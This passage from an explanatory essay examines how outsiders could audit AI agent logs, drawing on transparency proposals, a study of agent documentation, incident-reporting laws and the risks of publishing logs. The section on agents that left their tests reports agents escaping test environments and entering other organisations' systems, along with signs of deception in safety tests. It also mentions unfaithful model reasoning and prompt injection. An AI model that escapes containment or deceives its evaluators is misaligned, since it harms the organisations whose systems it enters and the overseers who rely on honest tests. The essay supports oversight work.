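All this evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. Their most useful proposal for outsiders is an "Auditability Card", on which a developer answers one question about each of the five requirements and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A department could add the card to its entry in a public register of algorithms, so that reporters would know which records to ask for, without making the log itself public.

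### Who counts as an authorised party?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is that "authorised parties" must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Developers should log the inputs, the tools the agent used, the results and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. Users should be able to inspect what the agent did for them. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

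Neither document gives the public a right to see any of this. A journalist could in principle be an authorised party, but if the company that runs the agent decides who is authorised, it can choose auditors who are unlikely to embarrass it. Even the woman waiting for her £640 might not qualify, because the agent's user is the department.

### What 63 public documents reveal

Outsiders who can't see the logs can still read what developers and researchers publish about their agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks, and recorded how clearly each described the agent's actions and the arrangements for checking and correcting those actions.

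| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or a record of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits on its authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| When it hands a problem to someone else | 7 | 43 | 13 |
| A check before an important action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independence of whoever checks the result | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 22 |
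| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because one document fell outside each of those questions. Many documents mentioned human review without explaining when it happened or what the reviewer saw. Shi and DiFranzo did not count trying again as repair, which is sensible because a second attempt might get the woman her £640 but would not recover the first payment from her former partner. The only document that clearly described how to challenge an action was about AI design in general, not a working agent.

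These counts don't show how common such safeguards are, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of detail, one person did the main coding, and companies may have controls they don't describe. A paper that tests whether an agent can fix software also has little reason to discuss appeals. The 17 other documents are a fairer test, and they showed the same pattern. Eleven clearly described the agent's tools and nine its records, but only one described a way to challenge an action, and none described a way to repair the damage. However, 17 documents are too few to support a conclusion about the whole industry.

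The study is more persuasive about people who never chose to use the agent. A booking agent might cancel another passenger's ticket. The former partner might receive a demand to return £640 without knowing that an agent sent it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier and giving different readers different views of the same record. The affected person would see the action that involved them, who was responsible and how to get it corrected, while an auditor would also see the permissions and the version of the rules. A department could add a public view showing the type of action, the date, whether an official approved it and whether the department later reversed it.

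### What companies must report after a serious incident

Most agent logs will stay private unless something goes badly wrong. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these include a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards.

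New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | For high-risk systems, usually 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 if critical infrastructure fails; for the most powerful models, "without undue delay" |
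| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National authorities or the European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public gets | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Yearly reports on AI safety from 2028 | No general duty to publish reports |

The New York deadlines and the 2028 start date come from the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new AI office may accept federal reporting standards as an alternative.

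Outsiders see few of these records. In California, officials may share an incident report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the bill, but they have no right under that law to read what a company reported.

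Even a leaked report might not include the agent's log. According to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, the company has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

Both American laws are mainly about catastrophes, so an agent that sent 10,000 benefit payments to the wrong accounts would probably not trigger either. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a benefits system that discriminates against women.

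### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, Anthropic announced that its models had also left a test and entered the systems of three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI disclosed two more cases and Britain's AI Security Institute published its own (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

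Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions may explain the omission, because an agent can enter another company's computers without injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe. OpenAI itself asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

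The companies deserve some credit for publishing these incidents, but each chose what to include in its own account. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more detail. If the attorney general needed a subpoena, a reporter had little chance of getting the logs by asking.

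In November the attorney general sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the intrusion, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit could make more of the record public than the reporting law does. If the state files parts of an agent's log as evidence, OpenAI will probably have to persuade a judge to seal them. But if the two sides settle early, the logs may never be filed in court.

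Outsiders had two other possible sources. The organisations that the agents entered presumably have their own records, which could confirm or contradict the companies' accounts. Independent testers can also publish their findings. The British evaluation found that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

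Sello would have been little help here. An agent that breaks in through a security flaw presents no permit, so the service has no key to lock a receipt with. If the agent used somebody else's permit, the receipt would go to that person, who might at least notice the misuse.

Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept a public promise, whereas they cannot tell if a confidential incident report is missing. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the risk of losing control of its models. In September, a watchdog called the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published them for its latest models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

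### What could go wrong if agent logs were open

Publishing whole logs would be a bad idea. The usual protections help with some of the risks more than others.

| Risk | Delay | Redaction | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | Helps if someone changes them first | Works well if the software finds them all | Helps, but readers don't need them |
| Personal data | Helps little | Works for fixed fields, poorly for free text | Helps if readers can't copy the data |
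| Lessons for attackers | Helps once developers fix the weakness | Helps if it removes the exact method | Helps most while the weakness remains |
| Copying the model | Helps somewhat as the model ages | Helps if it removes the model's reasoning | Helps if each reader sees only a small sample |

An agent's log may contain everything the agent read or typed, including the woman's medical evidence, her former partner's account number and the password for the department's payment system. Google has warned that attackers may target the logs, and Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning. The department can change the password before releasing anything, but the woman's diagnosis would still be sensitive. Redacting the free text would be as hard as it was for OpenAI's 20 million conversations.

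Leaving some material out of the log in the first place is safer. For example, the log could include a hash of the medical report while the report stays in her file. Nian and colleagues suggest such measures but admit they haven't shown which ones leave enough detail for an audit.

Shi and DiFranzo also object that detailed logs put staff under surveillance. An agent in a benefits office records who gave it instructions and when. Managers could use these records to monitor employees while claimants still had no way to correct a mistake. The department should therefore restrict what managers may do with the log as well as what outsiders may see.

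Attackers would be most interested in records of failures. A log of a successful prompt injection might include the exact sentence that fooled the agent, and they could try it on every other department with the same software. Security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish a flaw, and the same delay makes sense here. But developers may never fully fix a language model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. Where they can't, the public version of the log could describe the type of attack and the damage but leave out the wording. Vetted researchers who read the full log must be free to warn other users of the software.

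A competitor could also use the logs to train its own model to imitate the agent's (distillation). Logs are useful for this because they show how a model divides a task into steps and recovers from mistakes. But a competitor can usually collect a model's outputs by paying to use it, so a public log would help it much only if the log was very large or contained reasoning that the company hides from customers. Removing the reasoning would reduce the risk considerably. Observers would lose less than they might expect, because the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint.

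A licence could forbid training on the logs, as the new licences for court data forbid sharing that data with language models, but a breach would be hard to detect. Limiting how much each reader can see would be more reliable. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would still reveal common mistakes but would be far too small to reproduce a large model's general abilities.

For serious incidents, aviation offers a better model than SB 53. Bengio and colleagues note that competing aircraft manufacturers share accident data, and suggest that AI companies do the same. American investigators also publish their findings on major accidents, including relevant parts of the cockpit voice recorder transcript, though the law bars them from releasing the recording itself. After an agent enters someone else's systems, an independent investigator could similarly publish the steps that led to the intrusion once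 the affected organisations had fixed the vulnerability, and keep the rest of the log confidential.
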